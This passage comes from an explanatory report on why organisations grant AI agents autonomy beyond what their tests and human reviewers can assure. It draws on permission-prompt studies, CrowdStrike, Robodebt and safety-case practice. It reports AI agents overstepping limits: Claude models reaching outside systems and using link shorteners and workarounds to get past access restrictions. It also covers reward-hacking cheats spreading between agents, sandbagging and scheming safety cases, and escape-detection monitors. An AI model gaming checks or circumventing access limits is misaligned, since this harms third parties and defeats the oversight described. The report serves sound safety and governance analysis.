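People chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. The comparison with this group is weaker than the others because Yan assigned some of its members after random assignment had ended.

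The model had referred all seven overreach actions to a person, and people still approved 46% of them. The prompts used the same neutral wording as in the other groups and did not explain why the model had referred the action. Picking out the right actions for review is therefore not enough if the reviewer cannot see what is wrong with them.

Even so, people in Yan's study blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. This may be because they saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action's effect in everyday language, but the actions were also very different from shell commands. Approving overreach was not always a mistake. When people had to approve every action, 88% of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the overreach.

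### Reviewing finished work

At the retailer, engineers approve finished code changes rather than individual commands. They can read each change as a whole and may have more time, so the 13.6% figure may not apply.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data from January 2024 to April 2026 on 802 developers at a software company that had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests grew faster than the number of reviewers, as the argument about overloaded approvers would predict, and each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

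Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. If the lost comments had been catching many serious faults, more bad changes should have got through and needed reversing. But AI review expanded at the same time and may have caught those faults instead. Reversals also don't reflect problems nobody has noticed yet. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

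Reviewers can miss faults that they haven't been told to look for. *Less is More* (2022) describes an experiment in which 150 people reviewed 160 lines of code containing two planted security flaws. One flaw wrote users' passwords into a log, and the other protected stored passwords with a method that experts had long considered broken. Of the 33 reviewers given no special instructions, one found the password log and seven found the broken method. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 19 found the log and 25 found the broken method. Adding a checklist made little further difference.

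Skitka's "Verify" message did not help her students, perhaps because it was only a general reminder, whereas these reviewers were told what kind of problem to look for. Some reviewers without the instruction said they had focused on the code's structure, and three did not think finding such flaws was their responsibility. Even with the instruction, about half missed the password log. Fewer than a third of the people who opened the experiment finished it, and those who did may be more diligent than most.

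Medical studies show how much the reviewer's knowledge matters. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors checked AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four replies contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

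Human review worked much better for notes produced by speech-recognition software. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was at the appointment can compare the note with what was said, while a doctor checking a reply to a patient may have to work out the right answer from scratch. The paper also found that omissions can be particularly hard to spot, because nothing on the page is wrong. In one simulation it reports, editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per draft, far longer than people spend on a permission prompt.

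### Designs that help reviewers

Reviewers need to see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative, with some cases involving both. A prompt might name a script without showing what it would do to the files. The retailer could instead show an engineer that a change would raise 212 customers' bills by an average of $9, so the engineer can compare this with the intended effect.

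Reducing the number of prompts should also help, but probably not enough on its own. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a guard that refers five actions a day to a person can be safer than one that refers 500, because each referral uses up some of the reviewer's attention. But even fresh testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only 17% of dangerous commands. If a company sent fewer prompts that were just as hard to understand, its reviewers might not block many more.

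Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype built by engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company. A small model approved routine actions about 90% of the time and sent anything sensitive to a person. A Nuro engineer shelved the prototype once auto mode was available. Some commercial platforms now ask people for more than a yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon system that can hand control back to a person, who changes the details of an action or adds missing information before it runs. The document also recommends reviewing plans in advance and flagging irreversible actions.

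The choice of reviewer matters too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person who approves an agent's output should have relevant expertise and should not benefit from its approval. At the retailer, that would rule out an engineer whose bonus depends on releasing the change. The paper also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and monitoring for careless approvals. AI assistance may not make up for a poor choice of reviewer. A study cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers with AI assistance reported more minor problems but no additional serious ones.

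Thorough review by outsiders can find important faults, but it takes too long for a company to use it on every billing change. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers spent about four person-months on a single published argument that one of Google DeepMind's models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. They went through its claims one by one and looked for counterexamples. Among other problems, they found that the argument did not adequately support its premise that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm.

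A company could instead examine a small sample thoroughly. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors pick pieces of work and question the people responsible, who must explain them without AI assistance. If they cannot, any release that depends on the work stops until they can. Suppose the responsible engineers do not understand a quarter of the retailer's changes. Auditing 17 changes chosen at random would then give a 99% chance of finding at least one that they do not understand. If the share were 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. The proposal is untested, and an engineer who understands a change can still miss a fault in it.

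### A trial that would settle the matter

The best evidence would come from a randomised trial with engineers working on their own code, run by researchers who have no stake in the product. One group would decide whether to approve each action. A second would leave approval to a classifier, and a third would use the classifier but personally review high-stakes actions, with a plain description of each one's effects. The researchers would insert dangerous commands into the prompts and make sure none could run. Some commands should be obviously destructive, and others wrong only because of something the engineer knows, such as who owns a file. The researchers would also need to count the harmless actions each group blocked.

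The most useful result would be the share of the classifier's misses that people catch, which was 5% in Anthropic's experiment. If better-designed review raised this to 30%, a study with about 40 missed commands in each group would detect the improvement roughly four times in five. If the classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands, getting 40 misses would take about 360 engineers per group, with one dangerous command each. Researchers would need far fewer engineers if they used commands they already know the classifier misses.

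Researchers could test release approval the same way, by planting faults in finished changes that had already passed the company's evaluation. If reviewers caught most of those faults, a company that dropped approval would need much better tests to make up for the lost assurance. If they caught one in 20, dropping approval would make little difference, and companies that still rely on approval would have a wider autonomy-assurance gap than their policies suggest.

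## When the gap leads to failures at scale

A faulty change that gets past both the test and the reviewer may cost a company very little if one agent makes it once. The number of harmful actions grows with how often the agent is wrong, how fast it works, how long people take to notice and how many copies of it are running:

harmful actions = error rate × actions per hour × hours to detection × number of copies

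Suppose the online retailer runs 200 copies of an agent that updates customers' accounts. Each copy makes 2,000 updates an hour and gets 0.2% of them wrong, and engineers take six hours to notice. One copy makes four wrong updates an hour, or 24 before anyone notices, and all 200 copies make 4,800.

An error rate this low is easy to miss in testing. An agent that fails on 0.2% of cases has about a 55% chance of passing 300 test cases in a row. The retailer could halve the number of wrong updates by building an evaluation good enough to halve the error rate. It could also halve them by noticing problems in three hours or by running 100 copies of the agent.

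The formula ignores severity, counting a misspelt name and a deleted account as one harmful action each. It assumes that people stop the agent as soon as they notice a problem, and that one copy's mistakes don't affect the other copies. It also gives only an average, which can hide the risk of a disaster.

### Failures with a shared cause

Two hypothetical groups each contain 1,000 machines, and each machine has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The machines in the first group fail independently, while those in the second share a component, so either all of them fail or none do.

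| | Independent machines | Machines that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Typical year | 4 to 16 failures | No failures |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 in a year | Practically zero | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 at least once in ten years | Practically zero | 9.6% |

Engineers call the second pattern common-mode failure. A company can plan for about ten broken machines a year by keeping spares and a repair team, but these would be of little use if all 1,000 machines failed on one morning.

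The rate of shared failures is also hard to estimate from experience. The owner of the independent machines sees several failures every year and soon has a fair estimate of the rate. The owner of the linked machines has about a 60% chance of going 50 years without seeing one. Each year amounts to a single trial of the linked machines, even though there are 1,000 of them, so a long record without failures is weak evidence that they are safe.

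Copies of an AI agent usually run on the same model with the same instructions, and were all approved on the basis of the same evaluation. If the model misreads a certain kind of tax code, every copy will probably misread it. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that misbehaviour could be correlated across copies, and that a group of agents may be unsafe even when each is safe alone.

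### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. The company frequently sends it small files describing new attack techniques. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed more than 8 million Windows systems and left them restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

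The fault had been present since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of a new detection feature listed 21 inputs, while the Falcon program on customers' machines supplied only 20. In testing and in the first few updates, the rule for the 21st input was a wildcard, which accepts any value, so Falcon never tried to read that input. The July file contained a specific rule for it, which made Falcon read past the end of its list of inputs and crash Windows.

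The release gate, an automated program called the Content Validator, approved the July file because it checked the file against the definition, which specified 21 inputs. In safety engineering terms, the file passed verification against a specification that did not match the real program. The other checks missed the mismatch too. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st position, so they never tested a specific value there.

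CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three grounds for releasing the update: a stress test in March, "trust in the checks" that the validator performed, and the success of earlier updates. It does not mention anyone doubting the validator. There had been only four earlier updates of this type. Even if they had been fair trials, four successes could not rule out a failure rate of about 50%, and none had used the input that caused the crash.

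CrowdStrike controlled the release of these files much less tightly than the release of the program itself. It released new versions of Falcon in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not send out the files in stages, and customers could not choose when to receive them. CrowdStrike added both safeguards for the files afterwards.

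CrowdStrike detected the fault quickly and withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had been offline until then. Mac and Linux computers were never at risk. But withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later. In the formula, the large number of copies outweighed the short time to detection.

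A simple check on each machine to stop Falcon from reading past the end of its list would also have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike has since added one. The check does not depend on the definition or the validator being right, so it would have been less likely to fail along with them.

The update was not an AI agent, and CrowdStrike describes these files as separate from Falcon's AI models. But a company that automatically releases its agents' changes when they pass an evaluation could have the same weakness if all its checks rely on the same description of the system. Romanchuk and Bondar describe a cruder version, in which the software that coordinates agents looks for the words "tests: pass" in an agent's report and then treats the tests as passed without checking whether anyone ran them.

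### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, later investigated the scheme, and its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes it as "neither fair nor legal".

The system compared the income people reported each fortnight with the annual income their employers reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaged over the year, their income would be $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate $1,000 of unreported income for each fortnight on benefits and demand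 money back.

Averaging had been used before, but only in limited circumstances. Each year, staff had reviewed the roughly 20,000 most suspicious mismatches by checking the file, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 letters a week. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them.

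The only check left was the recipient's reply to the letter, and it was weak because silence counted against the recipient. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact. Some letters went to old addresses, and some people confirmed their annual income without knowing that the system would average it. By late January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

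#### Doubts about averaging

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. Policy staff warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The department advised that the law would have to change.

The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new law was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled staff at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the proposal. It found that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

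The Ombudsman's investigation could have stopped the scheme, but officials misled him, and his April 2017 report concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials cited the report against critics for the next two years, which gave other people a reason to trust the scheme.

#### Harm to people who could not easily object

Many recipients had little chance of proving the system wrong. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, but in the letters it asked about income from up to five years earlier. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The debt notices did not explain how the debt had been calculated. The department could take repayments out of current benefits and tax refunds, and it added a 10% penalty to debts.

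Some people appealed, and members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal overturned debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

The main problem was therefore stopping Robodebt after its errors had been detected. Newspapers were reporting many wrong debts by December 2016. The department paused the system in January 2017 to improve it, then resumed. The government did not stop raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, after legal challenges and advice from its own Solicitor-General. For Robodebt, the time in the formula has to include the almost three years between noticing the problem and stopping the system.

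The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. Averaging had affected about 99,000 people by January 2017, so most of the harm probably came after the problem was public. Refunds could not undo all of the harm. The Royal Commission describes families who received debt notices at Christmas, and refers to a press account of a young man's suicide.

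Robodebt supports the economic explanation of the gap better than most cases. The government expected the package of measures that included it to save $1.7 billion over five years, while its errors mainly harmed people with little money or influence. But the expected savings depended on ignoring those errors. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries, and never reached its savings target.

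Concealment also mattered, and none of the four explanations gives it much weight. Vaughan's account of NASA explains how senior managers can miss a hazard that nobody hides from them, but in the Robodebt case officials hid the problem. Better information about the quality of a test will not help if the people who have it can keep it from the decision-makers.

### Wide permissions in a test of Claude Mythos 5

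How much harm an agent can do depends on what its permissions let it reach. In a 2026 cybersecurity challenge, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the challenge's intended scope, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time. The model also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to models for general release, because such tests normally measure what a model can do without them.

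AISI was relying on the model to stay within the simulated network. No technical barrier guaranteed this, since an open internet connection let the model reach other systems. The purpose of the exercise was to find out what the model could do, so AISI had incomplete evidence about the model's abilities when it granted this access.

Nine of 43 runs is 21%, and a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. That rate applies to one challenge with the safeguards switched off, so it does not measure how often the model would overstep in ordinary office work. The small number of runs helped limit the harm, as did AISI's role as a testing body, since it was looking for dangerous behaviour and published what it found. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default.

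Anthropic had a similar problem in its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. AISI had chosen to allow internet access, whereas Anthropic and the partner that built its tests wrongly believed that Claude had none.

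Such errors are hard to reverse. If an agent breaks into another company's system, disconnecting the agent will not undo the intrusion, and the other company still has to find out what the agent read or changed.

The agent's error rate matters much less when a barrier works. If AISI had run the same challenge on a sealed network, the model could have tried to overstep in nine runs without reaching anyone outside. The retailer could let its account agent practise on copied records with no access to email. The agent might make just as many mistakes, but none would reach a customer.

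### Slow detection at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. The report groups Claude's actions into four kinds:

- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted.
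- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

In the last two cases, the safeguards restricted what Claude could open, and Claude found ways around them without a person approving each step. The retailer might face the same problem if it blocked its agent from a payments page but left another route to the same data.

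Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

One of the four cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August, at least six months later. At the rates in the retailer's example, 200 copies of an agent would make about 3.5 million wrong updates in six months, compared with 4,800 in six hours.

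An earlier scan for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the model did, in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. The scan missed the set of transcripts containing the January incident, which Anthropic found only while preparing records for METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found all four known incidents, but no others as severe. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare in Anthropic's tests, although it does not rule out a few more. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

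Anthropic had reasons to doubt its safeguards before October. It had disclosed the first three cybersecurity incidents on 30 July, and AISI published its own report on 4 August. But *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported only in October that the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Some of those evaluations may have seemed much less risky than a hacking test, and the harm was small.

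Anthropic has also tried to shorten the time to detection. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Detection is almost immediate when this works, but Anthropic still depends on later searches to find actions the classifier misses.

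### Spread between agents

Agents that work together can also copy one another's mistakes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would always fail. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

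The check was an automated program that labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. No person approved the work. In many of the experiments, agents could also see a shared record of what their teammates had submitted.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
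| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The figures come from different experiments with one OpenAI model, so small differences between the rows may not mean much, but the rise to 94% is too large to dismiss.

The label explains part of this. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, 96% copied it if the record said it had been accepted, and 68% copied it if an added line said an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even a rejected cheat gave agents a working method for passing a test that correct code would fail. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Rejecting a cheat therefore does not reliably stop other agents from cheating if they can still read it.

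Agents also cheated to pass a test when the record included a note that the test was faulty. The note reduced copying from 86% to 44% in one model and from 95% to 81% in another. A company creates a similar situation when it tells everyone its evaluation is unreliable but still uses it to decide what to release.

#### Larger groups of agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbours. Nothing in these networks carried an "accepted" label. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent started cheating to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random in the later rounds, so some of that difference may have come from problems that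 were easier to cheat on.

A shortcut found by one agent can spread to the others. Suppose each of the retailer's 200 agents has a 1% chance of finding a shortcut that fools the evaluation. If they worked separately, about two would use it. But there is an 87% chance that at least one agent finds it, and if that agent's change then appears in a shared log as accepted, most of the others might copy it. The error rate in the formula would no longer be fixed for each agent, because it would depend on what the other agents had done.

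A shortcut can spread among AI agents within minutes. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, according to tbreak, a technology site. One agent found a hole in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions to all the remaining problems had spread through a shared library. Other agents examined the fakes, complained and refused to continue, but this did not prevent the spread.

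#### Limits on the spread

Early warnings worked well in Vaid's experiments. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A warning from an honest teammate reduced that to 12, and two warnings to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, however, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. In the large networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

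The habit did not always last. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. If all of the retailer's copies ran on a model that behaved this way, their similarity would help, because they would all avoid the same shortcut. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

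Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Real teams of agents may meet faulty tests less often, and sound tests would accept their honest solutions too. The experiments are strong evidence that accepted cheating can spread between agents, but they do not show how often cheating starts in companies.

### Distrusted and wrongly trusted checks

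A bad check can lead to a large failure even where a survey would find no autonomy-assurance gap. CrowdStrike trusted its validator, so it might have reported no gap if VentureBeat had surveyed it in June 2024. It had the same problem as team A, which had a good record despite a worthless test. More trust in tests would have made such a failure more likely.

Robodebt is the clearest case of people granting autonomy despite known doubts. But those doubts were about whether the method was lawful and accurate, not about test results, and some of the people who approved the scheme never heard them. The loss of Challenger also followed documented doubts. Uber's managers distrusted their software but relied too much on the operator.

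The incidents with Claude are harder to classify. AISI gave wide access to a model whose abilities it was still measuring, which is close to a gap, but it was not relying on a test it thought was poor. In the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrongly trusted a barrier between Claude and the internet. By the time it cut live web access in October, it had several reasons to doubt its safeguards. Vaid built the fault into the test on purpose, so those experiments show what a bad check can cause, rather than why an organisation would rely on one.

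The written record may also make doubts look rarer than they were. The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard from 115 witnesses, some of whom had reasons to keep quiet. CrowdStrike wrote its own account of its failure, so an engineer there could have questioned the validator without the doubt reaching a public report.

These cases are known because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often relying on a doubted test leads to disaster. Suppose 20% of serious failures involved a test the company distrusted. If only 5% of companies relied on such tests, those companies would fail nearly five times as often as the rest. If half of companies did, they would fail only a quarter as often, perhaps because people who distrust a test watch its results more closely. Finding out which is true would require records from companies that relied on doubted tests and had no serious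 failure, and such companies rarely have a reason to publish them.

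## Ways to tie autonomy to evidence

Each explanation of the autonomy-assurance gap implies a different remedy. If the online retailer's engineers defer to a passing score, the approval step has to make them check. If standards slip with each release that goes well, managers have to fix limits in advance and let someone outside the product team enforce them. Neither change would help much if checking costs the retailer more than it saves. The remedy then would be to make the retailer pay for more of the harm. If the retailer relies on its agent's mistakes being small and reversible, it needs controls that keep them that way.

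Safety engineers decide how much evidence a system needs according to the harm it could do, before they see any test results. This rule is useful whichever explanation of the autonomy-assurance gap is right.

### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the electronic systems that keep industrial plants safe. Suppose the pressure in a tank will reach a dangerous level once in ten years, and the company will accept one explosion in 20,000 years. The system that relieves the pressure can then fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it is needed. That puts it at safety integrity level (SIL) 3, which covers failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Each level, up to SIL 4, allows a tenth as many failures as the level below.

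The level also determines how developers must work, because tests alone can seldom show that software fails as rarely as the level requires. Higher levels require more demanding methods, such as mathematical proof, and more independent assessors. The assessor can be a colleague who did not work on the system at SIL 1, but must come from an independent organisation at SIL 4.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets the software's level by the worst effect a failure could have. It then lists objectives that developers must meet, and someone other than the developer must check some of them.

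| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a program grants a refund if the customer returns an item within 30 days and the item is unused or faulty. At level C, tests must run every line of code, and a single test of a successful refund might do that. At level A, tests must also show that each of the three conditions can change the result on its own, which takes at least four tests.

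These methods do not transfer directly to a language model, because it has no lines of code that correspond to requirements such as the 30-day limit. The retailer could still apply them to the conventional software around its agent, such as a program that blocks oversized refunds. As in a chemical plant, this extra barrier lowers the level of rigour that the rest of the system needs.

Commercial aviation's safety record suggests that the approach works, although training, maintenance and accident investigation also contribute. The method is expensive, which gives companies a reason to understate the harm a failure could do. Boeing rated a malfunction of the MCAS flight-control software on its 737 MAX as only "major" in normal flight, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. MCAS contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A retailer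 could make the same mistake by assigning its agent a low level because it assumes engineers will catch bad changes.

### Safety cases with recorded doubts

Developers use an integrity level to determine how much rigour they need, and a safety case to argue that they have achieved enough. The retailer might claim in its safety case that its agent can safely settle refunds under $50 in one country. It would support that with smaller claims about the agent's error rate, the limit on each refund and the time needed to correct a mistake, each with its own evidence.

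The case should also record doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, the test set might contain no gift-card refunds. The retailer can answer this doubt by testing gift-card refunds or by excluding them from the agent's work. If it does neither, someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk has to do so in writing. Recording doubts turns an engineer's private distrust of the evaluation into a specific objection, and a manager who grants autonomy anyway has to explain why.

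*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind argued that this would take both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation. It tested the model for these abilities and concluded that the model did not have enough of them.

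The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked exceptional stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that this would be true in real use. DeepMind had listed several doubts itself and said its conclusion would hold for the near future, but it had not estimated the size of the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable. It also had not defined "severe harm" or specified whether the system included tools and long-term memory.

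The review makes three larger criticisms:

- **Evaluations:** Tests of a model's behaviour cannot by themselves justify a decision where failure could do great harm. DeepMind had not shown that the model was not deliberately underperforming, for example.
- **Human oversight:** DeepMind compared the model with employees under ordinary supervision. But models can work faster, produce more than people can review and make the same mistake in many places at once, and their supervisors are prone to automation bias and fatigue.
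- **Product tests alone:** Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also require evidence about how an organisation develops and manages its products.

The reviewers cite the trading firm Knight Capital as an example of harm that occurred under ordinary oversight and involved no stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

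The reviewers judged the argument by the standard for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used the argument to make one. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe. This is a recognised way to counter the developer's bias, but it makes a favourable verdict less likely. Bloomfield, one of the review's co-authors, helped to create the framework the review applied. The criticism of product tests is based on established practice in other industries, not on a comparison of AI companies that do and don't follow that practice.

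A decision to grant broad autonomy justifies four person-months of reviewers' time. But a safety case can become a formality. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". They treated the case as paperwork and missed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.

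### Reviews that make people check

Bloomfield proposes that people who rely on a safety case should have to show that they understand it. An "Understanding Basis" would set out why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. Each person involved would also write a "Personal Understanding Statement" covering how the system behaves, the evidence for and against it, and the remaining doubts.

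The proposal responds to the illusion of explanatory depth, a bias in which people believe they understand something until they have to explain it step by step. A manager at the retailer might feel confident about the refund evaluation but be unable to name a kind of request it omits. Bloomfield would add "designed friction", pauses and questions that stop reviewers from passively accepting automated output. Reviewers might have to retell a formal argument in plain language, find the flaw in a plausible but wrong one, or defend their conclusion without AI assistance.

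Bloomfield calls the work preliminary, and trials are still to come. The code reviewers found more faults once they knew which kind to look for. This gives the work some indirect support, because requiring a specific explanation also directs people's attention.

The retailer could also plant faults. If an engineer reviews 12 changes a day and 1 in 100 is faulty, a real fault appears about every eight working days. Planting one fault a day raises the rate to about 1 in 12, so the engineer has more reason to look. It also lets the retailer measure how many faults its reviewers catch. Airports do something similar, using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Reviewing the planted fault takes each engineer half an hour a day, and the retailer must make sure that the fault can never go live.

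These reviews lose their value if people can pass them without thinking. A manager could ask a language model to write the understanding statement, though asking the manager questions in person would make this shortcut harder. Engineers may also learn to recognise planted faults by their style.

#### Automation bias in European law

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply them in a way that enables overseers to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias. Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

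Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the Act's focus on awareness of automation bias as an attempt to de-bias human oversight. But awareness is a modest goal, and teaching the students in Skitka's study about the bias helped only partly. A company could give its staff a short course on automation bias and still have reviewers who miss most faults, so a record of how many planted faults they catch would be better evidence of effective oversight than the course.

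The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. Separate confirmation matters because two people looking at the same screen together may just accept the system's result.

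None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk uses, such as assessing whether someone should get credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the delay allows time for the necessary standards and support. The retailer's billing agent probably falls outside both groups, so the article would not close its gap even after 2027.

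### Fixed limits and an independent release authority

Writing down a limit before deployment makes drift visible. The retailer might decide not to release any billing change that fails more than two of the 400 test cases, and record why it chose two. A stop rule does the same for an agent already in use by specifying what result will end its autonomy.

Someone still has to enforce the limit when a release is late. At NASA, the manager who waived the O-ring launch constraint also ran the booster project. After the loss of Columbia, the investigation board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers, with separate funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Similarly, the retailer could let a small team refuse releases and have it report to someone other than the head of the billing product.

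Such a team slows releases. It may also refuse too many of them, because it takes the blame for an accident but gains nothing from a useful change. The retailer could ask it to publish how often it refuses, how long it takes and how often senior managers overrule it. If the team has never refused a release, either the changes are very good or the check is a formality, and planting faults would help the retailer find out which.

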